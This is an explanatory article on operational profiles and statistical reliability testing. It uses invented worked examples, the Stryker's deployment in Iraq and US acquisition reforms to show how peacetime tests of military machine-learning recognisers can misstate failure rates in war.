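# Operational profiles and whether tests of military machine learning represent wartime conditions

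## What a test result says about a machine-learning component

In reliability engineering, an operational profile describes how often a system will meet each kind of use or condition. Engineers write one because failure rates depend on how and where a system is used. A truck that breaks down once in 5,000 miles of motorway may break down far more often on rough tracks. Armed forces face this problem whenever they test equipment in peacetime for use in a war, because the ground and the enemy may differ from the test conditions. The problem matters a good deal for components built by machine learning, because their behaviour is learned from examples and nobody can tell from the code where it will stop being reliable.

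### What a recogniser does and how developers train it

A recogniser takes in an image or other sensor signal and outputs a label, such as "tank" or "truck", often with a box around the object. The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on a user's screen, and human analysts check the labels. A user can pick a detected target, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike from the same screen. CSIS reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. A recogniser can also sit inside a weapon, where its output may go to the guidance system instead of to an analyst.

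A machine-learning component learns to tell a tank from a truck from labeled examples, without anyone writing the rules. Developers collect images, people label each one with the right answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's coefficients (a vision model may have hundreds of millions) until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains this fairly standard routine to government test teams. Developers first put aside part of the data, typically 10 to 30 percent, for testing. They repeatedly split the rest into training images, from which the algorithm learns, and validation images, which they use to check progress and choose settings such as the number of layers in the network. Once validation performance stops improving, they usually train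 one last time on everything except the test images, make no further changes to the model, and run it on the test images.

That last run measures how well the model performs on pictures that were not used in its training. These pictures often come from the same collection as the training pictures, with the same cameras and the same stretches of desert. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, the ordinary test set may come from the same population as the training set. The manual therefore adds an independent test set, which testers withhold from the developers. This set shares no images with the others, must be "operationally representative", and must include examples unlike the training data.

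For scoring a test run, the Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes four outcomes for each label. A true positive is a tank that the model labels "tank", and a false negative is a tank that it misses. A false positive is a "tank" label on something else, and a true negative is the correct absence of the label. Accuracy is the fraction of all outputs that are correct. It can be very misleading when the thing of interest is rare. For example, a model that always predicts "no terrorist attack" would be almost perfectly accurate but useless. Recall is the fraction of real tanks that the model finds, and precision is the fraction of its "tank" labels that are correct.

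A model's precision, the share of its detections that are correct, depends on how common the target is in the field. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of tanks and puts a false "tank" label on 1% of scenes without one. About 99% of its "tank" labels are right if half the scenes contain a tank, but only about 49% are right if one scene in a hundred does.

### Developmental and operational testing

Militaries test systems at two stages. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still changing the system, and its results inform engineering and acquisition decisions. For a recogniser, much of this testing consists of running the model on stored images and counting errors, but it also covers the whole system that contains the model. In operational testing, representative users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The Department of Defense manual directs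 operational testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users, including whether users notice and react when the system does something unexpected.

A good result at the first stage may not carry over to the second. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module "may not correlate directly to operational performance". A recogniser might find nearly every vehicle in a set of stored images and still be of little help if its labels reach the operator too late or the operator no longer trusts them.

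Software researchers make a related distinction in confusingly similar terms. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues separate debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which aims to build confidence that a program is reliable. They admit that the names are arbitrary and that most techniques do some of both. The distinction is still useful because the two aims call for different test cases. Awkward cases, such as a half-buried vehicle at dusk, are good for finding defects, but a count of failures on hand-picked cases gives no estimate of how often the component will fail in service. For such an estimate, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) calls for test cases from a random process that produces each case with the probability it would have in actual use.

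### Demands, failures and the upper bound

A demand is one occasion on which the component must give an output. For a vehicle recogniser, that is one vehicle presented to it. A failure is a demand on which the output is wrong by a stated criterion. The criterion must be stated because some users would count a truck labelled "tank" as a failure, while others only want to know that a vehicle is there. False alarms on empty ground need a separate count, with empty scenes as the demands. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a demand drawn in the same way as the test demands ends in failure. Testers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate it as k/n, where k is the number of failures in n demands.

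The estimate could be lucky, so testers often add a confidence bound, a ceiling that allows for luck. The exact version starts from the binomial distribution. If demands are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of exactly i failures in n demands is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i demands fail. Adding up these chances from i = 0 to i = k gives the chance of k failures or fewer. That sum falls steadily as p rises, so as long as at least one demand succeeded, a single value of p brings it to 5%:

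Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

This value is the 95% upper bound. If p were higher, a result this good would occur in fewer than one test in twenty, so the method excludes higher values.

Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, derives it step by step and gives a spreadsheet recipe, BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k), which saves solving the equation by hand. His check case has 12 failures in 1,600 demands: the observed rate is 0.75% and the bound is 1.21%. Small samples leave a much wider gap. In NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, four defective items in a sample of 20 give an upper limit of 40%, twice the observed rate. (NIST presents this as the top of a two-sided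 90% interval, which is the same number as a one-sided 95% bound.)

When a test produces no failures at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for n of about 100 or more the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, traces it to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon whose new technique has harmed none of 30 patients can claim, on that evidence, only that the risk is below roughly 10%. Testers can also use the rule to plan how many demands to run. Scholz calculates that supporting a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 demands without a failure.

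The 95% describes the procedure: over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the bounds computed this way would lie at or above the true p. The tester will not find out whether the bound from any one test does. The 95% accounts only for chance in which cases the test draws.

The calculation also assumes that demands are independent and share the same p. Whatever defeats the recogniser in the first of a hundred video frames of one parked truck will probably defeat it in the rest, so the frames are not a hundred independent demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, note that analysts often assume independence. They derive conservative bounds for failure-free tests that account for the analyst's doubts about this assumption. Their Bayesian approach combines the test data with a probability distribution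 representing what the assessor believed beforehand.

### An invented recogniser goes to war

In this example, which uses invented numbers, testers present 1,000 vehicles to a hypothetical vehicle recogniser. Most of the test takes place by day in a desert, where the range is and where weather seldom cancels tests. The test also includes some temperate summer footage, some infrared footage at night, and 20 vehicles in snow. Then a war starts in a colder place, and the mix of demands changes to the one in the sixth column.

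| Operating condition | Test demands | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of wartime demands | Wartime share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert day | 600 | 12 | 2% | 60% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Temperate summer | 250 | 10 | 4% | 25% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Night infrared | 130 | 13 | 10% | 13% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Snow | 20 | 6 | 30% | 2% | 40% | 12.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 41 | 4.1% | 100% | 100% | 16.0% |

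The recogniser failed on 41 of 1,000 demands in the test, or 4.1%. With k = 41 and n = 1,000, the spreadsheet recipe is BETAINV(0.95, 42, 959), which gives an upper bound of about 5.3%. A recogniser with a true failure probability of 5.3% would fail about 53 times in 1,000 demands on average, and would fail 41 times or fewer in about one test out of twenty. A programme office could report in good faith that the recogniser fails on 4.1% of vehicles and, with 95% confidence, on no more than 5.3%.

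For the war, assume that the recogniser performs in each condition exactly as it did in the test. Snow is no harder than it was on the range, and the enemy has thought of nothing new. The expected failure rate is then the average of the four rates, weighted by how often each condition now occurs:

0.10 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.40 × 30% = 16.0%

That is about three times the bound. Over 1,000 wartime demands, the unit using the recogniser should expect about 160 failures, whereas the test report suggested at most 53. Snow accounted for 6 of the 41 failures in the test but would account for three quarters of the failures in the war.

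The 16.0% is a rough figure because the snow rate comes from only 20 vehicles. But even if the true rate in snow were 15%, half of what the testers saw, the wartime figure would be 10.0%, nearly double the bound.

One problem with the 4.1% is that it averages over unlike conditions. *Reliability Test Planning*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), defines reliability as the ability to perform a function "under given environmental and operating conditions". It tells testers not to pool data from different test events and calculate an average, and to account for the conditions of collection as far as possible. The bound has the same problem. Its formula uses only two numbers from the test, 41 and 1,000, so it would give the same 5.3% if all 41 failures had happened in the desert. Scholz describes p as a risk for "future operations under the same set of conditions", so interpreting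 the 5.3% requires knowing which conditions the test covered.

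## The operational profile in software reliability engineering

Software does not wear out the way a steel bolt does. Its instructions stay the same however often it runs, so when it fails, the cause is usually a mistake that was there from the start. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call this mistake a "fault" and reserve "failure" for an output that does not meet the requirements. A fault has no effect until some input makes the computer carry out the faulty instructions.

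Musa and Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, point out that some faults surface in normal use, while others can stay latent forever and never affect the reliability that the customer sees. Suppose a telephone billing program overcharges for calls that run past midnight on New Year's Eve. A phone company that serves households will get complaints every January, but one that serves only offices may use the program for ten years without any. Both copies of the program have the same fault, but calls from households trigger it far more often.

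It makes little sense to ask how reliable a program is without saying who will use it and for what. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the operational profile to record this. In *The Operational Profile* (1996), Musa traces the idea to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible so that the measured reliability would reflect real use.

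### From customers to operations

Musa and Ackerman (1989) define the operational profile as the inputs to a program and their relative frequencies. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines it more broadly as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Engineers cannot list every possible input to a large program, so in practice they list operations. An operation is a task that the system completes before starting another, such as producing one bill. The profile gives each operation a probability. The US military has a counterpart for whole systems, the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile.

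Musa's procedure identifies the operations in five steps, each dividing up the use found in the previous one. The table below follows one branch for a billing program that a supplier sells to several phone companies. The shares are invented, except those in the last row.

| Profile | What it lists | One branch of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Groups of buyers with similar needs | Large phone companies make 80% of demands, small ones 20% |
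| User | Groups of people who use the program in the same way | In large companies, billing staff make 90% of demands, the help desk 10% |
| System mode | Ways of running the system that engineers want to study separately | Billing staff make 75% of their demands in the month-end run, 25% on other days |
| Functional | Tasks as the user sees them | In the month-end run, 95% of demands are to issue a bill, 5% to correct one |
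| Operational | Tasks as the program carries them out | Of the bills issued, 75% are for accounts with no calling plan, 20% for national plans, 5% for international plans |

Multiplying down the table gives the probability of this branch:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.026

So about 2.6% of all demands come from billing staff at large companies who are issuing international-plan bills in the month-end run. Engineers repeat the calculation for every other branch that ends in an international-plan bill, then add the results to get the operation's overall probability.

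Functions and operations are easy to confuse. Billing staff see a single function, "issue a bill". If the program runs different code for each of three kinds of calling plan, engineers split that function into three operations, because a fault in the code for international plans will not affect the other two operations.

The last row comes from a worked example by Daughtrey, Wisniewski and colleagues (2013), in *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing*, which they prepared for the Pentagon's technical information center. Their hypothetical billing system has 12 operations. They calculate the probability of each operation by dividing the number of times it occurs by the total for all operations. Residential accounts with no calling plan and no overdue payment make up 91,646 of 154,286 bills, or 59.4%. Business accounts with an international plan and an overdue payment make up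 46, or 0.03%. On a real project, the counts could come from the logs of an earlier release, business reports or a simulation. Their rule of thumb is that developing the profile of a small system takes one to two weeks, though they acknowledge that there is little data on this.

### One program, two failure rates

Once the profile is written, the failure probability in use follows from a short formula:

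R = Σ qᵢθᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that a demand belongs to class of use i, and θᵢ is the probability that a demand of that class fails. The product qᵢθᵢ is the probability that a demand both belongs to class i and fails. If the classes cover all use and do not overlap, these products sum to R, the probability that a demand fails. The letter R is a little misleading, since the probability of success is 1 − R. The 16.0% for the invented recogniser in wartime was calculated this way.

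Suppose the billing program has the failure probabilities in the second column below. One phone company serves mostly households and has roughly the handbook's profile. The other serves exporters, and most of its accounts have an international plan.

| Calling plan | θ | Share of bills, household company | Share × θ | Share of bills, exporters' company | Share × θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 75% | 0.075% | 20% | 0.020% |
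| National | 0.2% | 20% | 0.040% | 20% | 0.040% |
| International | 4.0% | 5% | 0.200% | 60% | 2.400% |
| Total (R) | | 100% | 0.315% | 100% | 2.460% |

The same code produces about one wrong bill in 317 for the household company and about one in 41 for the exporters' company. A supplier who tested the program on the first company's mix of bills and quoted the result to the second would understate the second company's error rate by a factor of nearly eight, even if the test were large enough to make sampling error negligible.

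The calculation assumes that θᵢ is the same for both companies, which is reasonable if their international bills are similar. The assumption fails if the exporters call countries whose tariffs the household company's customers never use, because "international" then covers two different kinds of demand.

In Musa and Ackerman's acceptance test, the buyer and the supplier first agree on an operational profile, then draw test runs at random from it until the failures are few enough to accept the program or many enough to reject it. Musa and Ackerman also state that a constant failure rate is a fair model only if both the software and its operational profile remain unchanged.

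### Rare operations that matter

If testers draw their cases from the profile, the most common operations get the most tests. Musa counts this as a main advantage. Projects often run out of time, and if testing stops early, the operations people use most will already have had the most testing.

Tests that follow an operational profile can miss operations that are rare but very important. In a test of 1,000 bills drawn from the handbook's profile, there is about a 74% chance that none would be an overdue business account with an international plan. A phone company can tolerate missing that case, but missing the operation that restores all customer records after a crash would be more serious.

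Musa recommended testing such operations more often than they occur. In *Driving Automated Open-Architecture Testing*, Luqi, Berzins and Dailey (2009) of the Naval Postgraduate School recommend something similar for weapon software. They describe a model that generates test inputs at random from probability distributions, and suggest overweighting the extremes of those distributions. They add that testers often want a worst-case profile as well as a normal one, to check that the software also performs under stress.

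Extra tests of a rare operation distort the overall failure rate, however. Suppose that restoring records makes up 0.1% of use and fails 5% of the time, while everything else fails 0.3% of the time. Testers devote 200 of their 1,000 tests to restoring records. The failure rate they should expect in the test is

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.3% = 1.24%

whereas the failure rate in use is

0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.3% ≈ 0.30%

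The raw test result is about four times too high. The testers can easily correct it if they have kept a separate count for each operation, by putting the two rates back into the formula with the true shares. With 200 attempts at restoring records, they can also estimate how often it fails. A test that followed the profile would have included about one attempt.

Even the corrected figure is a poor measure of the danger. If programmers made the restoring operation perfect, R would fall by only 0.005 percentage points, because R counts a lost database and a misprinted bill as one failure each. Anyone who depends on a rare operation needs to see its failure rate separately.

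Musa and Ackerman discuss a related practice called testing compression, in which testers avoid repeating similar cases so that they find new failures sooner than users would. This makes the failure rate higher in the test than in operation, so testers divide it by a compression factor. In the article's example the factor is 2, so the expected rate in operation is half the rate in the test. But the factor depends on how users spend their time, so one calculated for the household company could be badly wrong for the exporters' company.

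### Objections to the method

The profile of a new system is a guess, because nobody has used the system yet and there are no logs. Daughtrey and colleagues accept this and advise engineers to estimate the rates with users and experienced colleagues, for instance by the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Luqi and colleagues would also calculate how much confidence the data support in each distribution, much as a tester calculates a bound on a failure rate. That helps when data are scarce, but if the data describe a different kind of use, more of the same data will only make engineers more confident in the wrong profile.

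Another complaint is that a list of operations leaves out too much. The same operation can succeed on a small database and fail on a large one, or work on one computer and crash on another that is short of memory. Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer proposed an extended operational profile in 2004 to deal with this. The survey *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014) cites their model. Musa and Ackerman's 1989 definition is less open to this objection, because the inputs to a program include data as well as commands.

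Engineers can answer this objection by adding the missing conditions to the profile. Luqi and colleagues model the inputs, including how one input depends on another. Adding conditions makes the list of operations much longer. The handbook's 12 operations come from two types of customer, three calling plans and two payment states. Adding five sizes of database and four levels of load would turn them into 240, and Daughtrey and colleagues want at least one test case for each operation. They suggest merging operations when the budget is too small, which brings back some of the original problem. The objection is stronger still for an image recogniser, because its list of operations would have only one entry, "label this image".

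The 2014 survey sorts the profiles in the literature by their features, the boundary of the software they describe, what they depend on, and when and how engineers develop them. It offers a common model that could support a standard. It also identifies many research questions about how to define and develop a profile that were still open 21 years after Musa's article.

Profiles also go out of date once customers have the product, because people use it in ways the designers did not expect and reach faults that the tests did not exercise. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a similar gap at Bell Labs, where researchers used a profile to test a large industrial system. The reliability measured in the beta test, a trial with outside users before full release, differed from what they had expected. They attributed the difference to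 the operational profile and changed their system test.

Suppliers can keep a profile current by measuring use. Musa and Ackerman suggest building meters into the product to count commands or transactions. Customers would report the counts from time to time. This works well for a billing program, whose use changes slowly and whose owners have good reason to send in the counts, but less well if use changes faster than the supplier can collect the data. Luqi and colleagues insist on retesting proven software when its environment changes, even though people often reuse software to avoid new work.

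### How much an error in the profile matters

The formula for R gives a first answer. If engineers use estimated shares q̂ᵢ in place of the true shares qᵢ, the error in R is

Σ (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ)θᵢ

Mistakes in the profile affect R only to the extent that failure probabilities differ between classes. A guess that 50% of the exporters' bills are for international plans, when the true share is 60%, would give an R of 2.07% instead of 2.46% if the missing 10 points were put under "no plan". If programmers then repaired the international code so that it failed only 0.1% of the time, like the code for accounts with no plan, the same wrong guess would cause no error in R.

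Real projects are more complicated because programmers repair faults during the test. Engineers therefore use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it into the future. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, testers have seen 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. The model estimates that the failure rate began at about 13 per hour and is now 0.85, with an upper confidence limit of 1.47.

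Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, tested four such models on programs simulated as random flow graphs. When they introduced errors into the operational profile, the error in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. The formula above is linear, so it cannot explain this result alone. A likely cause is that a wrong profile also changes which faults the testers find and repair, and so changes the θᵢ as well as the weights.

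Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, reached the more reassuring result that errors in the profile did not heavily affect the models' estimates. The size of the effect depended strongly on how accurately the system had been tested. They used a software system whose faults they knew in advance, so they could compare the estimates with the actual growth in reliability under different profiles.

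These results conflict less than they appear to. Thorough testing removes faults from rare operations as well as common ones, so the θᵢ differ less and a wrong profile distorts the estimate less. But if testing neglected one operation and a new user spends most of the day on it, the old estimate can be wrong by a large factor, as it was for the exporters' company.

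## The Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile

The Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile, or OMS/MP, is the US military's version of Musa's profile. It states how units will use a new vehicle, aircraft or weapon, describing the tasks, events, duration, frequency and environment of each mission and of each phase within a mission. *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering Guidebook* (Glenn, Dube and colleagues, 2022), a US Navy handbook, takes this definition from a Pentagon manual.

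The operational mode summary lists the missions and how often each occurs, in peace and in war. The invented summary below is for a scout vehicle that carries the recogniser from the earlier example.

| Mission | Share of missions in peace | Share of missions in war | Miles | Sensor hours | Rounds fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 20% | 60% | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Convoy escort | 20% | 20% | 120 | 6 | 10 |
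| Move to a new base | 60% | 20% | 100 | 4 | 0 |

The mission profile takes one of these missions and sets out what happens from start to finish. For reconnaissance it might read as follows.

| Time | Task | Ground | Sensor | Climate | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00–06:00 | Drive to the search area | 30 miles, hard road | Off | Temperate, 12°C, dark | Artillery |
| 06:00–10:00 | Search for enemy vehicles | 20 miles, cross-country | 4 hours | Temperate, 20°C, clear | Tank company |
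| 10:00–16:00 | Watch a crossroads | Stationary | 6 hours | Temperate, 25°C, clear | Tank company, drones |
| 16:00–18:00 | Drive back | 30 miles, hard road | Off | Temperate, 22°C, clear | Artillery |

### From a mission mix to a test

The U.S. Army's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) allows a vehicle's failure rate to be expressed per mile, hour, round or cycle. It accepts reliability data only from tests that run long enough in conditions similar to those in the OMS/MP.

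Suppose the Army wants 90% confidence that the scout vehicle averages at least 1,000 miles between failures. If failures come at a constant rate per mile, a vehicle that barely meets the requirement has an e^(−T/1,000) chance of driving T miles without one. That chance falls to 10% at about 2,300 miles, so a vehicle passes if it drives that far without a failure. If it fails once, the procedure extends the test to 4,000 miles. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three, with miles in place of demands and 10% in place of 5%.

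The mode summary turns those miles into missions. An average wartime mission covers

0.60 × 80 + 0.20 × 120 + 0.20 × 100 = 92 miles

so 2,300 miles make 25 missions: 15 of reconnaissance, 5 escorts and 5 moves. Along the way the crew would run the sensor for 200 hours and fire 350 rounds. The peacetime mix reaches the same mileage in 23 missions, but with only about 129 sensor hours and 138 rounds. A test that followed it would be just as long by the odometer and would tell the Army much less about the gun.

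When an OMS/MP sets the percentage of use in each environment, Army testers must follow those percentages. For example, in 2000 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command wrote an OMS/MP for the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle. The Command expected Strykers to spend 20% of their time on hard roads and 80% driving cross-country (Alfieri and McKeon, 2008, *Striker Suitability Challenges in a Complex Threat Environment*). If testers treated those as shares of distance, a 2,300-mile test would have 460 miles of hard road and 1,840 miles of cross-country driving.

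The OMS/MP also sets the length of a mission, which affects the reported chance of completing it. In 2019 DOT&E reported that an upgraded Stryker had a 93% chance of completing the 140-mile mission in its OMS/MP without a "system abort", a failure serious enough to stop the mission. At a constant failure rate, this means an average of about 1,930 miles between aborts. If the OMS/MP had specified a 280-mile mission, the same vehicle would have scored 86%.

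### Who checks the percentages

The Service that wants the system approves its OMS/MP. Glenn and colleagues advise basing it on the concept of operations or on the combat scenario "deemed to be the most representative". Choosing the most representative scenario requires a judgement about a future war, and the profile may be based on that scenario alone.

The programme's reliability engineer then reviews the document. In the four-step procedure that Glenn and colleagues describe, the engineer refines the OMS/MP if necessary, makes sure that the mission time and what counts as a failure are defined, and studies whether the design could meet the requirement. The engineer reports any significant problems and repeats the steps until the requirement is feasible. The engineer could find that no affordable vehicle would survive so much cross-country driving, but is less likely to find that the vehicle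 will spend most of its time in cities, because none of the four steps compares the percentages with records of earlier operations. Army testers who find an OMS/MP unclear ask whoever wrote it to explain.

Glenn and colleagues tell the engineer to summarise the OMS/MP in the first phase of a major programme and update the summary in each of the four later phases, including after the system enters service. The Navy also reviews how it supports each in-service system every five years. Reviewers compare assumed reliability with achieved reliability, and projected fuel efficiency with actual fuel efficiency. They are not required to compare planned use with actual use, so if a system breaks down more than expected, they may struggle to tell whether the design is poor or the profile has changed.

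The guidebook recognises that conditions matter. Engineers translate the users' reliability requirement into a separate figure for the contractor, partly because a system in the field has more parts that can fail than the one the contractor tests. Glenn and colleagues point out that these differences "are not statistical variations or confidence intervals". A wider interval around the contractor's test result would therefore not allow for them.

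### Strykers in Iraq

The Army sent its first Strykers to Iraq in 2003, after a shortened test programme. According to Alfieri and McKeon, who taught at the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, crews there spent about 80% of their time on hard roads and 20% cross-country, almost the reverse of the split in the OMS/MP. Most missions resembled police work in a city, and drivers often had to mount kerbs.

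The Army had developed the Stryker for settings that included urban terrain, so Iraqi cities were inside the vehicle's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it was supposed to work. The planners misjudged how often those conditions would occur.

They also underestimated how much crews would drive. The programme office put the tempo of operations at 6 times the plan, and other people Alfieri and McKeon interviewed put it as high as 10 times. In slides on the same study, Alfieri and McKeon calculate that Strykers averaged 7.31 miles a day in the United States and 35.59 when deployed, nearly five times as far. That ratio compares deployment with use at a home base, not with the plan, and they warn that the mileage records may be inaccurate.

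According to *On Point II*, a US Army history of the war in Iraq, the Army's normal peacetime rate for Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles was 800 miles a year. A sample of Abrams tanks in October 2003 covered more than 700 miles in a month. Because the peacetime rate was a basis for budgets and training, this is weaker evidence than the Stryker figures that a wartime profile was wrong, but it shows that a peacetime rate is a poor guide to wartime use.

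The Army also changed the Stryker itself, adding a 5,000-pound cage of slat armour to stop rocket-propelled grenades. To carry the extra weight, crews had to raise the tyre pressure from 80 to 95 pounds per square inch. The automatic inflation system could not hold that pressure, so crews set it by hand and checked it three times a day. Many wheel spindles developed fatigue cracks, and drive shafts wore out early.

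The evidence is mixed on whether the wrong profile made the vehicle unreliable. The first two Stryker brigades in Iraq reported average readiness of 96%, above the goal of 90%. Readiness can overstate reliability, because a Stryker with one broken subsystem could still count as ready for a different mission, and mechanics kept vehicles running by replacing whole power packs when only a hydraulic reservoir had cracked. But spares and repairs also cost slightly less on deployment, at $6.74 a mile compared with $7.39 in the United States.

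One possible reason is that hard roads are kinder to most parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Stryker aborts a mission once per 4,000 miles on hard roads and once per 900 miles cross-country. Under the planned mix, the distance between aborts is

1 / (0.20/4,000 + 0.80/900) ≈ 1,070 miles

With the shares reversed, it rises to about 2,370 miles. On those figures, the mistake in the OMS/MP would have made the test too pessimistic.

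The calculation assumes that a mile of hard road in Iraq was like a mile of hard road in the test. This was clearly untrue for the wheels, because the vehicle was now heavier, its tyres were harder and its driver was mounting kerbs. Engineers with separate failure rates for the two kinds of ground could have corrected in a few minutes for the new share of miles driven on each, but they could not have worked out the wheels' new failure rate from any test of the old vehicle on smooth roads.

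The operational test did little to close this gap. Beforehand, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that the test would produce relatively little vehicle operating data and that the Army would run it without the extra armour. The panel wanted the Army to keep collecting reliability data after the test. That proved difficult in Iraq, where the threat and the vehicle kept changing and crews in danger gave paperwork a low priority.

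### A reference mission without percentages

Planners also write a related document, the design reference mission, which sets out the threats and surroundings that engineers should design for. *The Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft Design Reference Mission* (Lilly and Russell, 2003) describes the one for the patrol aircraft that the US Navy later named the P-8A Poseidon. It has 11 operational situations, each set in a real place and lasting a few days. Two are major wars, six are smaller operations, a category that includes evacuations and peacekeeping, and three are peacetime patrols. These situations contain 41 tactical situations, or specific engagements, with details of the friendly and enemy forces, their positions, the enemy's tactics and the physical environment, including the weather in January and July and the risk of icing.

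The analysts began with the Navy's list of requirements and a draft description of how crews would use the aircraft. They made a matrix showing which types of warfare and scenario would best exercise each requirement. Then they wrote the situations and adjusted them until every requirement appeared at least once. Several Navy organisations accepted the 11 situations at a one-day meeting in May 2001, and a Navy team approved the 41 engagements over two days that August.

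This is a sensible way to make sure designers overlook nothing, but it does not produce a profile. A requirement that appears once may matter on every flight or once in ten years. Lilly and Russell do not give the share of flying hours for any situation, and counting the situations does not supply it. Major wars make up 2 of the 11, or 18%, but a squadron might go years without one and then fly nothing else for months. The reference mission is therefore closer to an operating envelope. Engineers can use it to ask whether the aircraft would cope with ice on a January patrol, but not to estimate how many failures to expect in a year. Someone would have to add the hours for each situation to turn it into a test schedule like the one for the scout vehicle.

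Lilly and Russell call the reference mission primarily an engineering and design tool, and they expected the Navy to revise it throughout the programme. Its threat appendix would have been an early candidate for revision, because the Navy's authoritative threat assessment came out only after the reference mission.

### After the end of JCIDS

Glenn and colleagues use a definition from the manual for the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the Pentagon approved requirements for new weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, the order to dismantle JCIDS came on 20 August 2025, after joint bodies had set requirements for 22 years. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a 7 November memorandum from the Office of the Secretary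 of War, has each Service determine its own requirements. It required the Joint Staff to rescind the JCIDS instructions and manuals within 120 days, and officials to remove references to JCIDS from the Pentagon's acquisition rules.

A replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026. According to an official briefing, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, the Services now choose the format of their requirements documents, and the joint council that used to validate them asks only for certain data fields.

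The November memorandum and the briefing do not mention the OMS/MP. Whether a new programme must have one, and what to call it, is now mainly up to the Service that buys the system. A Navy instruction from before the reform, SECNAVINST 5000.2G (April 2022), includes an OMS/MP in the minimum content of a reliability programme for urgent purchases, major programmes and the "middle tier", a fast route for prototyping and fielding equipment. The end of JCIDS does not by itself cancel that instruction. The Air Force was still issuing temporary rules in the summer of 2026, with its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026). Army testers who follow the 2008 procedure will still need someone to supply the percentages, whatever the document is called.

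The new process also has a faster track for urgent needs in a war that has already begun. The briefing allows 15 days to validate such a need and a year to field a first version, and accepts compromises in training and in how well units can sustain the equipment. Planners can see what the war looks like, so their profile may be better than one written in peacetime, but they will have less time to test against it.

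### What a mission profile leaves out for a recogniser

Miles, hours and rounds are useful units because they measure what wears a machine out. Driving 20 miles cross-country wears a suspension about the same amount whether the vehicle passes a wheat field or a wood, but a recogniser faces a different test in each.

For 06:00 to 10:00, the scout vehicle's mission profile lists four hours of searching, 20 miles cross-country, 20°C, clear weather, and an enemy tank company in the area. The vehicle could match this line exactly by crossing open farmland, where it sees most enemy vehicles from the side, or by driving up a wooded valley, where it meets most of them head-on, half hidden by trees. The failure rates and shares below are invented.

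| How the enemy vehicle appears | Failure rate | Share of demands, farmland | Share of demands, wooded valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view, in the open | 2% | 80% | 10% |
| Front view, in the open | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Side view, half hidden | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Front view, half hidden | 35% | 1% | 40% |
| Overall | | 3.5% | 19.9% |

For every 40 enemy vehicles it encounters, the recogniser should get one or two wrong on the farmland and about eight in the valley. Because the line doesn't specify the four shares, any failure rate from 2% to 35% is consistent with it, even if the rate for each view is known exactly. A test team could follow the OMS/MP exactly, film everything on farmland, and report a failure rate of 3.5%.

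The line also leaves out the number of demands. Four hours with the sensor on could mean 5 vehicles or 500, depending on where the enemy is and how far the crew can see. "Tank company" gives some idea of the targets, but doesn't specify how many are trucks or which model of tank the enemy has brought. Objects that merely look like targets are missing too. If the recogniser labels one tractor in five as a tank, it will raise about 40 false alarms on a harvest morning with 200 tractors and about 2 on a winter morning with 10.

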